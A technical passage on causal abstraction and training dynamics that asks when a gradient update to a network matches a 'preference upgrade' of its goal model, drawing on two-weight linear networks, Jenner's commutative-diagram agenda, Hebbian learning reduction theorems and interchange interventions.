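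Geiger and colleagues work through a larger case, a network that receives four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and decides whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand so that four neurons in the first hidden layer hold the first pair's result and four others hold the second's. There are 81 possible inputs. To test both results at once, one runs the network on one input while replacing the first group's activations with those from a second input and the other group's with those from a third. There are 81³ = 531,441 such combinations, and they provide code that verifies the condition. Such a complete check is impossible for a language model, but its neurons are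 just as open to intervention. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with the weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure and set with perfect precision.

Real networks often spread a variable over neurons that also carry other variables. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons hold two inputs, each 0 or 1, in a coordinate system tilted by 20°. The inputs (1, 0) produce activations of about (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) produces (0.34, 0.94). Each neuron depends on both inputs, so no division of the neurons into groups can separate the inputs. Geiger and colleagues first rotate the activations back by 20°, which loses no information, and then align the new coordinates. Researchers have to find this rotation as part of the map, and a later section explains how they search for it.

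### Approximate abstraction

High-level models in science rarely fit exactly. The ideal gas law, for example, only approximates how real gases behave. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) therefore measures the distance between the two sides of the condition. In the paper's first version of this measure, the error is the largest distance under any allowed intervention and any background conditions, after matching the background conditions of the two models as favourably as possible. If this error is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. If it is 0, the model is an exact τ-abstraction.

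In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the size of the error depends on whether we measure the average or the worst case. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, while the high-level model adds only multiples of ten, so τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. Given 17 and 25, the low-level sum is 42, which τ turns into 40. The high-level model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. If all last digits are equally likely, this happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5, while the worst is 10.

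The worst-case error limits the error of every prediction, but the average error does not. Suppose a goal model correctly predicts an assistant's choice on 99% of prompts. The errors might be scattered at random, or the assistant might depart from the goal model on every prompt about one subject that makes up 1% of prompts. The average error is the same in both cases, but the second assistant could be dangerous to anyone who asks about that subject, and its average error would rise if users asked about it more often. For people who can tolerate small errors, Beckers and colleagues also propose measuring the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size.

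The worst-case error, however, can depend on interventions nobody would ever make. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. One could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a model that treats temperature as one number would then predict badly. A heater with a fan almost never produces such a state. They therefore average the error over an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention.

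For cholesterol, suppose we use Risk = Total − 100, and 95% of the diets that bring the total to 200 do so through LDL. The model is exact for those diets. For the other 5%, which raise HDL to 80, it predicts a risk of 100 when the true risk is 40. The worst error is therefore 60, but the average error is 3. A doctor could reasonably use this model for the population as a whole, but it would mislead anyone on the rarer diets.

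When Beckers and colleagues average over the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, they still take the worst case over the high-level interventions themselves. Geiger and colleagues let the user choose the distance, the probability distribution over interventions, and the statistic, such as the mean or the maximum. Researchers who test networks usually measure agreement over a distribution of interventions, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes, so a reported score means little unless the distribution is reported too.

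### One set of weights at a time

All of these definitions compare two fixed models. Training produces a new low-level model, so the modeller has to check the condition again. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which studies how to concentrate a behaviour in fewer components, notes that fine-tuning can change which attention heads take part even when it preserves what the group of components does.

The equality detector shows why a second check may not settle what training changed. After the gradient step, the input (1, 1) produces the activations (0.1, 0) instead of (0, 0). The alignment above no longer fits, because it assigns no value to that pattern and maps the output of 0.1 to "different". If the researcher had instead counted any activation or output below 0.5 as 0 from the start, the alignment would have fit the old network equally well, and it would still fit the new one with the same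 high-level model. Whether training broke the detector therefore depends on which alignment the researcher chose, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

The fit of one goal model before training and the fit of another afterwards are separate facts, because the state map τ takes activations to high-level values while the weights stay fixed. To compare the two routes from the first section, the developer also needs a map from whole sets of weights to goal models.

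## When a training update matches a preference upgrade, and what a mismatch shows

A *model map*, written A, takes a whole set of weights and returns the goal model that a network with those weights implements. Let T be the training update and U the preference upgrade. The two routes from the first section agree on the weights θ if

A(T(θ)) = U(A(θ))

The left side is the top route and the right side is the bottom one.

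The definitions of causal abstraction don't determine the map A, because several goal models may fit the same network, or none may. The developer therefore has to choose which goal models to consider, how to search for an alignment, how to round activations, and how to handle ties. These choices must stay the same before and after training. Otherwise the developer could change whether the gradient step counts as breaking the equality detector by choosing how to round afterwards.

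T also has to be defined carefully. It includes the training examples, their order and the learning rate. Many training methods keep a running average of past gradients, so the same T can change two networks with identical weights differently. For these methods, θ has to include the averages too.

### Which updates have a matching upgrade

A developer with no particular upgrade in mind can ask whether any rule U matches T. One does exactly when any two weight settings that share a goal model before the update also share a goal model after it. The set of all weight settings with the same goal model is called a fibre of the model map, so the condition is that T maps each fibre into a single fibre.

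The proof is short. If U matches T, and θ₁ and θ₂ have the same goal model, then

A(T(θ₁)) = U(A(θ₁)) = U(A(θ₂)) = A(T(θ₂))

so they still have the same goal model after training. For the other direction, suppose T keeps fibres together. To find U(m) for a goal model m, pick any weights that implement m, train them, and read off the result. Any other weights that implement m would have given the same answer, so this defines a rule, and the rule matches T by construction. No other rule does, except that U can do anything to goal models that no weights implement.

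A single training run can show that a particular upgrade, such as ⇑truth, doesn't match the training update. It can't rule out every upgrade, because a developer can always define one that turns the network's old goal model into its new one. To rule out all upgrades, the developer needs two networks that had the same goal model before training and different ones after it.

If one step matches U at every weight setting, then n steps match n applications of U. The reverse is false, because a whole training run can match an upgrade even if none of its individual steps matches one, as the example below shows.

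### A network with two weights

The smallest counterexample is a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b:

y = a·b·x

Let x be how pleasing a reply is, and y be how much this adds to the reply's value for the assistant. The goal model keeps only the product w = a·b, which is the importance of approval. It describes behaviour perfectly, since y = w·x on every input.

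The developer now trains the network to stop valuing approval, using the input x = 1, the target y = 0 and half the squared error as the loss. At w = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1. Let k be the learning rate times this gradient, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives k = 0.1. The gradient for each weight is the gradient for w times the other weight, so the step is

a′ = a − k·b
b′ = b − k·a

Two networks that both start at w = 1 come out differently:

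| Weights before | w before | Weights after | w after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.81 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | (1.95, 0.3) | 0.585 |

A rule that uses only w would have to map w = 1 to both 0.81 and 0.585. The best compromise, 0.6975, is off by 0.1125 for each network.

The difference can change which reply the assistant prefers. Suppose truth has a fixed importance of 0.7. Before training, both assistants prefer a false but pleasing reply to a true but unwelcome one, because approval has an importance of 1. After one training step, only the first assistant still does. A goal model that recorded only the ranking of truth and approval would fail here too.

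This happens because each weight's gradient depends on the other weight. In the second network, the large a gives b a large gradient, so b falls by 40% while a falls by only 2.5%. *Position* (2025), which reviews work on larger networks of this kind, likewise reports that if the layers are very unequal in size, training changes only the smaller one.

Smaller steps don't solve the problem. With k = 0.01, w falls by about 0.020 in the first network and 0.042 in the second. Each step produces a smaller gap but also less progress, and the second network still learns about twice as fast.

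### Adding the missing variable

The repair is to add a second variable to the high-level model, c = a² − b², which measures how unequal the weights are. It is 0 for the first network and 3.75 for the second. Multiplying out the new weights gives

w′ = (a − k·b)(b − k·a) = w(1 + k²) − k(a² + b²)

Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the sum a² + b² equals √(c² + 4w²). The same kind of calculation for c gives the second line of the upgrade:

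w′ = w(1 + k²) − k·√(c² + 4w²)
c′ = c(1 − k²)

The weights affect k only through w, so these rules can be applied without knowing a and b separately. The enlarged model therefore commutes exactly for every training example and learning rate. For the second network, the first rule gives the correct value, 1.01 − 0.1 × 4.25 = 0.585, and c falls from 3.75 to 3.7125.

But c has no effect on present behaviour, so the two networks give the same output on every input. Their outputs also match if an experimenter replaces the hidden activation with one from another input, because the result is always w times that other input. The difference appears only when the experimenter sets the hidden activation to an arbitrary value. Setting it to 1, for example, makes the first network output 1 and the second 0.5. A developer could thus test a goal model thoroughly, find no errors, and still be unable to predict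 what training will do. A goal model may need variables that don't affect present behaviour, because they determine how the network learns.

Such a variable can matter even after a training run that went as planned. If the developer keeps repeating the step, w approaches 0 in both networks, so the whole run matches the upgrade "set the importance of approval to 0". But the first network ends near (0, 0) and the second near (1.9, 0). If the developer later trains the assistant to care about approval again, the second network starts learning at once, while the first barely changes because each of its gradients is proportional to a weight that is almost 0.

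Theorists often replace steps with *gradient flow*, an idealised training process in which the weights move continuously. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, find that under gradient flow this network's c stays constant, while w changes at a speed of √(c² + 4w²) times the gradient. The developer could then measure c once and treat it as a fixed number. In real training, c is only approximately constant. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves constancy for gradient flow but not for gradient descent, which matches the factor 1 − k² above. *Noether* (2021) derives different conserved quantities for gradient flow and for two kinds of training with momentum, so a variable that completes the goal model under one training method may not complete it under another.

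### Larger networks

In the two-weight network, the repair removes almost all of the abstraction. The values of w and c determine both weights, except that both signs could be flipped together, so the "high-level" model is nearly the network itself. Whether a small addition can be enough in a bigger network depends on the network.

Sometimes it can. Give the network many hidden neurons, each with its own pair of weights, so that w is the sum of all the products aᵢ·bᵢ. Let s be the sum of the squares of all the weights. The same algebra gives

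w′ = w(1 + k²) − k·s
s′ = s(1 + k²) − 4k·w

Two numbers are therefore enough however many weights the network has. Marcotte and colleagues prove the corresponding result for gradient flow. But the difference in size between the layers is no longer enough. A network with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) and a network whose weights are all 0 both have w = 0 and layers of equal norm, but only the first can learn.

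With several inputs and outputs, the product of the layers and the difference between them are both matrices. Marcotte and colleagues prove that if the difference starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, the product's change depends only on the current product and the starting weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that gradient flow preserves this property of the difference. For starting weights without it, Marcotte and colleagues prove that no such rule exists, provided both layers have full rank and the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and the output. Two training runs can then start from the same weights and reach the same product, yet the next example may change that product differently in each. To predict the change, the developer would also have to know the training history. *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) likewise notes that its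 general theorem on these networks gives no closed description of the reduced dynamics.

All these networks are linear. Marcotte and colleagues study networks of ReLU neurons, which output 0 whenever their input is negative. They summarise a network by the products of weights along its paths, and for almost any starting weights this summary follows its own rule under gradient flow. But their proof shows that, near the starting point, the summary and the conserved quantities together determine every weight. This is the two-weight repair on a larger scale, and it offers little help to someone who wants a goal model with five variables.

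Nobody knows what the counterpart of c would be for language models. According to *The geometry of the deep linear network* (2024), the balance between layers is clearly important in linear networks, but its form in deep learning more generally is still unknown.

### What a mismatch can reveal

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to rank honesty first, and the goal model read off afterwards differs from the upgraded one. There are at least five possible explanations, which call for different responses:

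| What may have gone wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The map was wrong before training | Test the old goal model by intervening on the untrained network |
| The map went out of date | Refit the map after training |
| The goal model omits a variable | Train several networks from the same fibre and compare them |
| The data asked for a different upgrade | Try other upgrades and check their predictions |
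| No goal model of the chosen kind fits | See whether every refit fails |

**The map between the goal model and the network may be wrong.** This explanation is the easiest to check, and it has to come first because the rest of the comparison is meaningless if the map is wrong. For example, if a single "flattery" variable covers both behaviours that Yao and colleagues distinguished, intervening on it should change both.

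**An outdated map.** Besides moving a variable to different activations, training can change how well any single way of reading that variable works. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied networks that represent shape and colour. They measured the direction in the activations that separates squares from circles, once for red objects and once for blue ones, and tracked the angle between them. In an image network, the alignment of the two directions rose and fell during training and levelled off well short of perfect. When the alignment was poor, a classifier that had learned shapes from red objects made more mistakes on blue ones. A map with one direction for "honesty" could similarly work across topics at one stage of training and only on some of them at another. If refitting the map restores the match, the assistant's goals changed as intended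 and only the reading failed.

To test whether the goal model is missing a variable, the developer needs networks with the same goal model but different weights. An easy way to make them is to double all the weights into a ReLU neuron, including its bias, and halve the weights out of it, which leaves every output unchanged. Another is to double the query matrix and halve the key matrix in an attention layer, since only their product affects the output. The developer then trains the original and the altered copy on the same data. If their goal models then differ, no single upgrade of the goal model they shared can match the training of both.

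Kunin, Raventós and colleagues made comparisons of this kind in *Get rich quick* (2024). They first solved a network with several inputs and one hidden neuron, where the direction of the product of the output weight and the input weights determines how much each input counts relative to the others. Suppose one such network has an output weight of 2 and input weights of length 0.5, and another has an output weight of 0.5 and input weights of length 2, with the same product. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, their equations imply that at first the size of the product changes at the same speed in both networks, but its direction turns 16 times as fast in the first. If the inputs were truth and approval, an assistant with the first network's weights would start shifting its priorities 16 times as fast as one with the second's.

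They also trained ReLU networks to imitate a smaller "teacher" network, varying the balance between the layers while keeping the overall scale of each neuron's contribution fixed. At a small overall scale, networks with a heavier output layer developed neurons that lined up with the teacher's, but networks with a heavier first layer did not. The omitted variable can therefore affect what a network learns as well as how quickly.

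An update that doesn't match the intended upgrade may match a different one, because training examples usually fit more than one description. The pairs that Ma and colleagues used could teach an assistant to value truth or simply to hold on to its answers. Valuing truth doesn't explain the loss of correct updating on EX-FEVER, and holding on to answers doesn't explain the gain on PopQA. Since some upgrade fits any single run, the developer should choose the alternative upgrade using some networks or situations and test it on others.

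**No fitting goal model.** The network may choose its replies by a collection of habits that no small set of goals summarises. This is the hardest explanation to establish, because a failed refit rules out only the goal models and alignments that the developer tried. The developer could also wrongly conclude that a goal model fits, because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make almost any model appear to fit. A later section covers this problem.

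The two-weight network shows how the tests work together. The model y = w·x fits both networks perfectly before training, so the map was correct. It also fits perfectly when refitted after training, with w = 0.81 in one network and 0.585 in the other, so the map can still work after training and goal models of this kind do fit. No other upgrade would remove the mismatch, because both networks start at w = 1 and an upgrade cannot send 1 to two different values. The remaining explanation is that the goal model is missing a variable. In a real network, several of the explanations may be true at once, and fixing one could still leave a mismatch.

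### Jenner's proposal and leaky abstractions

The condition A(T(θ)) = U(A(θ)) is an instance of a more general proposal in Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023), that an abstraction of any computation should make a square commute. Jenner treats a computation as a set of memory states and a function that performs one step. An abstraction discards part of each memory state, and it is consistent if what remains is enough to work out what will remain after the next step. An earlier post, *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, motivates this with a robot that, to catch a ball, needs to predict where the ball will go without predicting every pixel from its camera. *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* extends the square from changes over time to other operations, such as adding two numbers. Jenner's condition applies directly to training, which is a computation whose memory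 state is the weights and whose step is T.

An abstraction can commute without being useful. Jenner gives two trivial cases that always commute, one that keeps all the information and one that keeps none. Among goal models, the first is a list of every weight, which can predict any training update. The second contains only the statement "this network has goals", which never needs to change. Jenner therefore also requires the abstraction to be as small as possible and to help predict something we care about.

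In *ejenner's shortform*, a collection of brief notes, Jenner restates consistency in terms of which states an abstraction treats as equal, which amounts to the fibre criterion. Jenner then proves that any information one wants to keep is contained in a smallest consistent abstraction. Applied to training, this means that every goal model has a smallest enlargement that commutes with a given T. This enlargement treats two weight settings as the same if their goal models agree now and after any number of updates. For the two-weight network, an enlargement that works for every training example must include a² + b², because the next value of w depends on it, and w and a² + b² together are enough. In a language model, the smallest enlargement might include most of the weights.

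Requiring only smallness also allows a kind of cheating. Jenner notices that an abstraction can run the whole remaining computation inside the map and store only the answer. In training, the equivalent would be to define a network's goal model as the goals it will have once training is finished. This commutes perfectly if the preference upgrade does nothing, but the developer has to complete the training to read off the goal model. Jenner concludes that the map itself should be simple.

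A reader commenting on Jenner's agenda raised the more practical objection that useful abstractions almost always leak. On this view, exact commutation is a rare special case, and the errors and their consequences should be the main subject. The reader estimated that a safety result requiring exact commutation would have only a 20% chance of being useful, and guessed that it would leave out 90% of the work.

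Jenner agreed that practically every abstraction of a neural network will leak, but disagreed on two points. First, it isn't clear how much difficulty the leaks add. Errors might build up and become the main problem, but finding consistent abstractions efficiently, and applying them to anything, is already hard in the exact case. Second, even if most of the difficulty comes from leaks, it is reasonable to study the exact case first, as long as the lessons carry over to leaky abstractions. Jenner also accepted that one should look at leaky abstractions early to check whether those lessons carry over.

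Jenner later became less enthusiastic about using abstractions to detect when a network produces an output for unusual reasons, and the shortform lists staying too attached to this idea among Jenner's research mistakes. Jenner still thought the idea might have merit, but regretted not comparing it with simpler methods sooner. This counts against one application of the framework more than against the reply about leaks.

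The two-weight network gives each side some support. If a developer only uses networks with equal positive weights, c is always 0 and the model with w alone commutes exactly, by the rule w′ = w(1 − k)². If the weights are slightly unequal, with c = 0.1, the rule still predicts the first step from w = 1 to within 0.00025. But as training goes on, w shrinks and c hardly changes. By the time w has fallen to 0.05, the same inequality makes each step over 40% larger than the rule predicts. An error that was negligible when the developer tested the goal model can therefore become important later in the same run. A later section covers how far such errors can accumulate.

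## A learning rule for which the match is proved

The two routes agree exactly for at least one learning rule. In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024) prove a formula that gives a small network's behaviour after training from its behaviour before training. This formula serves as the upgrade U on the bottom route, although the paper doesn't mention causal abstraction. It belongs to *neural network semantics*, a field that treats networks as models of a formal logic.

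### A network as a set of rules of thumb

In these networks every neuron is either on or off, so the state of the whole network is the set of neurons that are on. A word such as "bird" stands for a set of neurons. The theory assumes that someone has already worked out which neurons stand for what. Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022) acknowledge in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning* that this is a major unsolved problem.

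Suppose an experimenter switches on the neurons in a set S and keeps them on. Any other neuron turns on if the weights on its connections from active neurons add up to at least a threshold. Prop(S), short for propagation, is the set of all neurons that end up on, including those in S. The network classifies φ as ψ if switching on the neurons for φ eventually switches on all the neurons for ψ.

Take a network with two inputs, robin and penguin, followed by a neuron for bird and then one for flies. The threshold is 1 and the weights are:

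| From | To bird | To flies |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0 |
| Penguin | 0 | −1 |
| Bird | – | 1 |

Switching on robin gives bird an input of 1, so bird turns on and then turns on flies. Therefore Prop({robin}) = {robin, bird, flies}. Switching on bird alone also turns on flies. But switching on penguin and bird together gives flies an input of 1 − 1 = 0, so flies stays off. The network classifies birds as flying, except for penguins.

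In ordinary logic, extra information never removes a conclusion. Here it can, which makes the network's inferences *nonmonotonic*, like everyday rules of thumb. Balkenius and Gärdenfors proposed reading networks this way in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (1991). Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* summarises and extends a proof from 2001 that all networks of the right kind obey a known system of rules, CL, and that no further rules hold for all of them. One rule is that adding something to the input that the network would have switched on anyway doesn't change the final state, so {robin} and {robin, bird} lead to the same one.

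### Hebb's rule, repeated

Leitgeb's result describes a network that doesn't learn. Schultz Kisby and colleagues add the oldest and simplest learning rule for neurons, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 and which people often summarise as "neurons that fire together wire together". If neurons m and n are both on, the connection from m to n grows by the learning rate η. Otherwise it stays as it was:

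new weight = old weight + η · xₘ · xₙ

Here xₘ and xₙ are 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off.

If we train the example network on {robin} with η = 1, then robin, bird and flies are all on, so the three connections between them each grow by 1. The connections from penguin don't change. Repeating the step makes the three weights grow without limit, but at some point the growth stops affecting which neurons turn on. *Hebb\** is the update that repeats the step until then. Schultz Kisby and colleagues give a number of repetitions that is always enough:

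(t − |N| · w) / η, rounded up, and at least 1

Here t is the threshold, |N| is the number of neurons, and w is the lowest total of negative incoming weights at any neuron. In the example this is (1 + 4)/1 = 5. After five repetitions, the weight from the bird neuron to the flies neuron is 6. If the experimenter switches on the penguin and bird neurons, the flies neuron receives 6 − 1 = 5 and turns on, so the exception for penguins has disappeared even though no penguin appeared in the training.

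The formula gives more repetitions than necessary. In this network, one repetition would have been enough to lose the exception, because it raises the weight to 2, and 2 − 1 reaches the threshold.

Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024) describe a similar loss in *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning*, a poster on the same work. They build a network in which birds fly and penguins don't, then train it on puffins. Puffins share so many features with penguins that the network then classifies penguins as flying too.

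### The reduction theorem

The main theorem predicts such losses without any training. Let S be the set of neurons that the training switches on, and B any input that someone might try afterwards. Reach(X) is the set X together with every neuron that one can get to from X by following connections forward, whatever their weights. Then

Prop after Hebb\* on S, applied to B = Prop(B ∪ (Prop(S) ∩ Reach(Prop(S) ∩ Prop(B))))

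where ∪ combines two sets and ∩ keeps only what they share. Every Prop on the right side uses the old weights.

For the example, S is {robin} and B is {penguin, bird}. We can work from the inside out:

1. Prop(S) is {robin, bird, flies} and Prop(B) is {penguin, bird}, so they share {bird}.
2. Reach({bird}) is {bird, flies}.
3. Both of these neurons are in Prop(S), so both stay.
4. Adding them to B gives {penguin, bird, flies}, and Prop of that set is the same set.

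So the theorem correctly predicts that flies will turn on. If the input is penguin alone, Prop(B) is {penguin}, which shares no elements with Prop(S). The theorem then predicts no change, which is correct, because penguin alone turns nothing else on before or after training.

The proof relies on Hebb\* making every connection between two neurons in Prop(S) strong enough to outweigh all the negative weights. An input that turns on one of these neurons therefore turns on every neuron of Prop(S) in later layers. All other connections keep their old weights, so the rest of the network responds as if someone had switched those neurons on by hand. Schultz Kisby and colleagues checked the proofs of the main theorem and its most important lemmas in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

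The theorem also shows that stronger inhibition can't preserve the exception. The prediction for {penguin, bird} depends only on robin turning on both bird and flies, and on there being a connection from bird to flies. If the weight from penguin to flies were −1000 instead of −1, the formula would give 4,001 repetitions, and flies would still turn on at the end. To preserve the exception, a designer would have to change which neurons robins and penguins share.

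### Why the repetition matters

In the terms of the previous section, the high-level model is a table that lists Prop(S) for every set S, plus the wiring that determines Reach. For four neurons, the table has 16 rows. Hebb\* is the training update, and the theorem gives the matching upgrade, which computes the new table from the old one. Two networks with the same wiring and the same table before Hebb\* must therefore have the same table afterwards, even if their weights differ.

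A single step of Hebb's rule fails this test. Suppose two copies of the penguin network differ only in the weight from bird to flies, which is 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Their tables are identical, because 1.5 − 1 is still below the threshold. Training both on {robin} for one step with η = 0.5 raises the weights to 1.5 and 2. On {penguin, bird}, flies now receives 0.5 in the first copy and stays off, but receives 1 in the second and turns on. No rule that uses only the table and the wiring could predict this difference.

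This helps to explain why earlier work on single steps got less far. Kisby and colleagues proposed axioms for one step of Hebb's rule but couldn't say whether statements about the trained network reduce to statements about the network before that step. The two copies show that they don't, at least in a language that describes only Prop and Reach. A developer would need to add the sizes of the weights, or something equivalent, to the high-level model.

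One of the 2022 axioms is also too strong. It implies that learning can only add to the neurons that an input turns on, but Kisby and colleagues' own example contradicts this. Their network at first classifies penguins as flying. They train it on orcas, zebras and pandas, which are black and white like penguins but don't fly. This strengthens a connection to a hidden neuron that inhibits the neuron for flying, so penguins no longer turn that neuron on, while birds in general still do. The 2024 theorem allows for such cases, because the neurons it adds to the input may inhibit others.

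### The reduction axiom

Schultz Kisby and colleagues turn the theorem into reduction axioms like the ones for preference upgrades. In their notation, [φ]ψ means that ψ holds after the network learns φ. K corresponds to Reach, and T, which in this section means "typically" and not the training update, corresponds to Prop. For plain features, "not", "and" and K, learning makes no difference of its own. For example, [φ]Kψ is equivalent to K[φ]ψ, because learning never changes which connections exist. Only T needs a more complicated axiom:

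[φ]Tψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (Tφ ∨ K(Tφ ∨ T[φ]ψ)))

This matches the theorem symbol for symbol if we read T as Prop, K as Reach, ∧ as set union and ∨ as set intersection. Kisby and colleagues explain the seemingly backwards use of union for "and" by noting that a network shown a red apple turns on both its apple neurons and its red neurons.

The 2024 paper, however, defines "and" as intersection and Tψ as the set of neurons that "not ψ" does not turn on. Under those definitions, the axiom is correct only if T¬φ replaces both occurrences of Tφ. As printed, the axiom would imply that training on robins makes the penguin neuron by itself turn on bird and flies, but training on robins doesn't do this. The correction does not affect the equation between sets.

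As with preference upgrades, the axioms turn any question in this language about the trained network into a question about the untrained one. Schultz Kisby and colleagues conclude that if the axioms for K and T alone are complete, then so is the whole logic of Hebb\*. They call this the first completeness theorem for any learning policy on neural networks, but leave open whether the axioms for K and T are complete.

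They also see a practical use. If one can build a network to satisfy any consistent set of statements in K and T, one can build it with guarantees about learning, such as "the network classifies ψ as ρ, and will still do so after learning φ". They connect this to AI alignment, but note that developers would usually want such guarantees at every step of training, not only at the end.

### Plausibility is not preference

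Schultz Kisby and colleagues interpret Hebb\* as a *plausibility upgrade*. Logicians often model beliefs by ranking possible worlds from most to least plausible. "Birds typically fly" is then true if birds fly in the most plausible worlds that contain them. A plausibility upgrade changes the ranking in response to new information. On this reading, a network that has learned about robins treats anything that shares a feature with a typical robin as if it also had the typical robin's later features.

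But Hebb\* doesn't behave like the lexicographic upgrade from the section on preferences. Suppose no animal is both a robin and a penguin. Upgrading "robin" lexicographically would leave the order among the penguin worlds unchanged, so the most plausible penguins would still be flightless. Hebb\* removes this exception for penguins. Schultz Kisby and colleagues leave open how exactly Hebb\* relates to the upgrades logicians already know.

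Orders of plausibility and preference have the same formal structure, so replacing "at least as good" with "at least as plausible" doesn't change the definitions of the upgrades. But someone can find rain more plausible than sunshine and still prefer sunshine. The theorem is therefore about how a network's expectations change, not its goals.

Relabelling the neurons doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose robin becomes "harmless request", bird becomes "request", penguin becomes "dangerous" and flies becomes "comply". The theorem then predicts that enough Hebbian training on harmless requests will make the network comply with dangerous ones too. This would be a useful warning, but the table would still record only which actions follow which inputs. A goal model also needs something that ranks the possible actions, such as the Value variable in the assistant's goal model.

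### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on five assumptions, most of which fail for modern language models:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | In a modern language model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons are either on or off | States can then be sets, and a strong enough connection turns a neuron fully on | Fails, because activations vary continuously |
| There are no cycles | Activity settles into one final state | Holds for a single pass through the network |
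| Every neuron connects directly to every neuron in later layers | A shared neuron can turn on all the later neurons that training involved | Fails, because most pairs of neurons have no separate weight of their own |
| Weights can grow without limit | They must outweigh any inhibition | Fails, because training is finite and often includes a penalty on large weights |
| Training continues until behaviour stops changing | Differences in the old weights then stop mattering | Usually fails, because developers stop earlier |

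Leitgeb shows that a network with cycles may never settle. In one small network, two neurons excite each other, and for a certain input they switch forever between both being on and both being off, so there is no final state for Prop to describe.

Missing connections cause a different problem. Suppose robins turned flies on through a direct connection, and the only path from bird to flies ran through a third neuron that robins don't turn on. Reach would still lead from bird to flies, so the theorem would predict that {penguin, bird} turns flies on after training. But training on robins would never strengthen that path, so flies could stay off.

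Unlike ordinary training, Hebb's rule also has no target. It strengthens whatever the network already does. Schultz Kisby and colleagues prove that training on an input never changes which neurons that input turns on, so it can only change the response to other inputs. A developer therefore couldn't correct an assistant's answer to a question by training on that question with Hebb's rule, whereas a gradient step is designed to make such a correction.

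### What kind of upgrade is backpropagation?

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing a network's gradient. Schultz Kisby and colleagues call a logical analysis of it a major long-term goal. In their 2024 talk *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning*, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss list "What kind of preference upgrade is backpropagation?" among their open questions.

Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, comes closest so far to an answer. Aravanis studies networks with inputs of 0 or 1 and a single yes-or-no output, with no restrictions on the weights or on the neurons in between, and treats the set of inputs that get a "yes" as the network's beliefs. Aravanis proves that, under one condition, every training step amounts to a lexicographic revision, which adopts a new belief, followed by a moderate contraction, which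 gives one up.

The condition is that the network's answer to each input changes at most once during training. Aravanis doesn't claim that this always holds, but reports that it did in two small experiments. In one, a network learned to output "yes" when at least two of three bits are 1. It began by outputting "yes" for all eight combinations, and each of the four wrong answers then changed exactly once. In the other, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images.

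This result shows much less than the theorem about Hebb\*, because it doesn't predict anything. Aravanis constructs the new belief for each step by comparing the network's outputs before and after that step. At one point in the first experiment, the network went from outputting "yes" whenever at least one input was 1 to outputting "yes" whenever a or b was 1. The construction describes this as adopting the belief "a or b", which is what the network computed after the step. If another network had given the same outputs before the step but different ones after it, the construction would have supplied a different belief. So the result shows that one can describe each step as a known kind of upgrade, but not that the old beliefs and the training example determine which upgrade. Aravanis leaves the exact relation between the training data and these beliefs to future work.

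The theorem could also be a useful guide if ordinary training resembled Hebb's rule closely enough, but it doesn't apply to the training that looks most Hebbian. *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (2025) compares the direction of the gradient update with the direction that Hebb's rule would give. In both simple networks and Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the two directions became more similar with stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With little or no weight decay, the gradient update sometimes pointed slightly against the Hebbian direction, and in larger networks some layers occasionally did so even as weight decay increased. But Hebb\* requires the weights to grow without limit, which strong weight decay prevents.

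## Finding the map with interchange interventions

The theorem about Hebb\* assumes we know which neurons stand for "bird" and which for "flies". In a network trained by gradient descent, nobody knows this in advance, so researchers have to find the map by experiment. Their main tool is the *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input.

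### The procedure

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* divides the work into proposing a high-level model, searching for an alignment, and testing that alignment. In more detail, the researcher does the following:

1. Write a high-level model that solves the same task as the network.
2. For each variable in the model, choose a place in the network that might hold it, such as a few neurons in one layer.
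3. Pick two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Run the network on the source and save the activations at the chosen place.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that place with the saved activations.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model by giving the variable its value from the source and keeping everything else from the base.
6. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many other pairs.

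*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If IIA is 100% over every possible combination of inputs, the high-level model fits the network exactly under these interventions. If it is low, the researcher tries another place in the network or another high-level model.

The swap distinguishes this method from a *probe*, which is a classifier that learns to predict a variable from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that variable.

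An early application compared two networks on a difficult set of logic questions in English. One was based on BERT, an early language model, and answered 88% correctly. Its activations partly matched a high-level model that works through the sentences phrase by phrase. The other answered 46% correctly and showed no such match.

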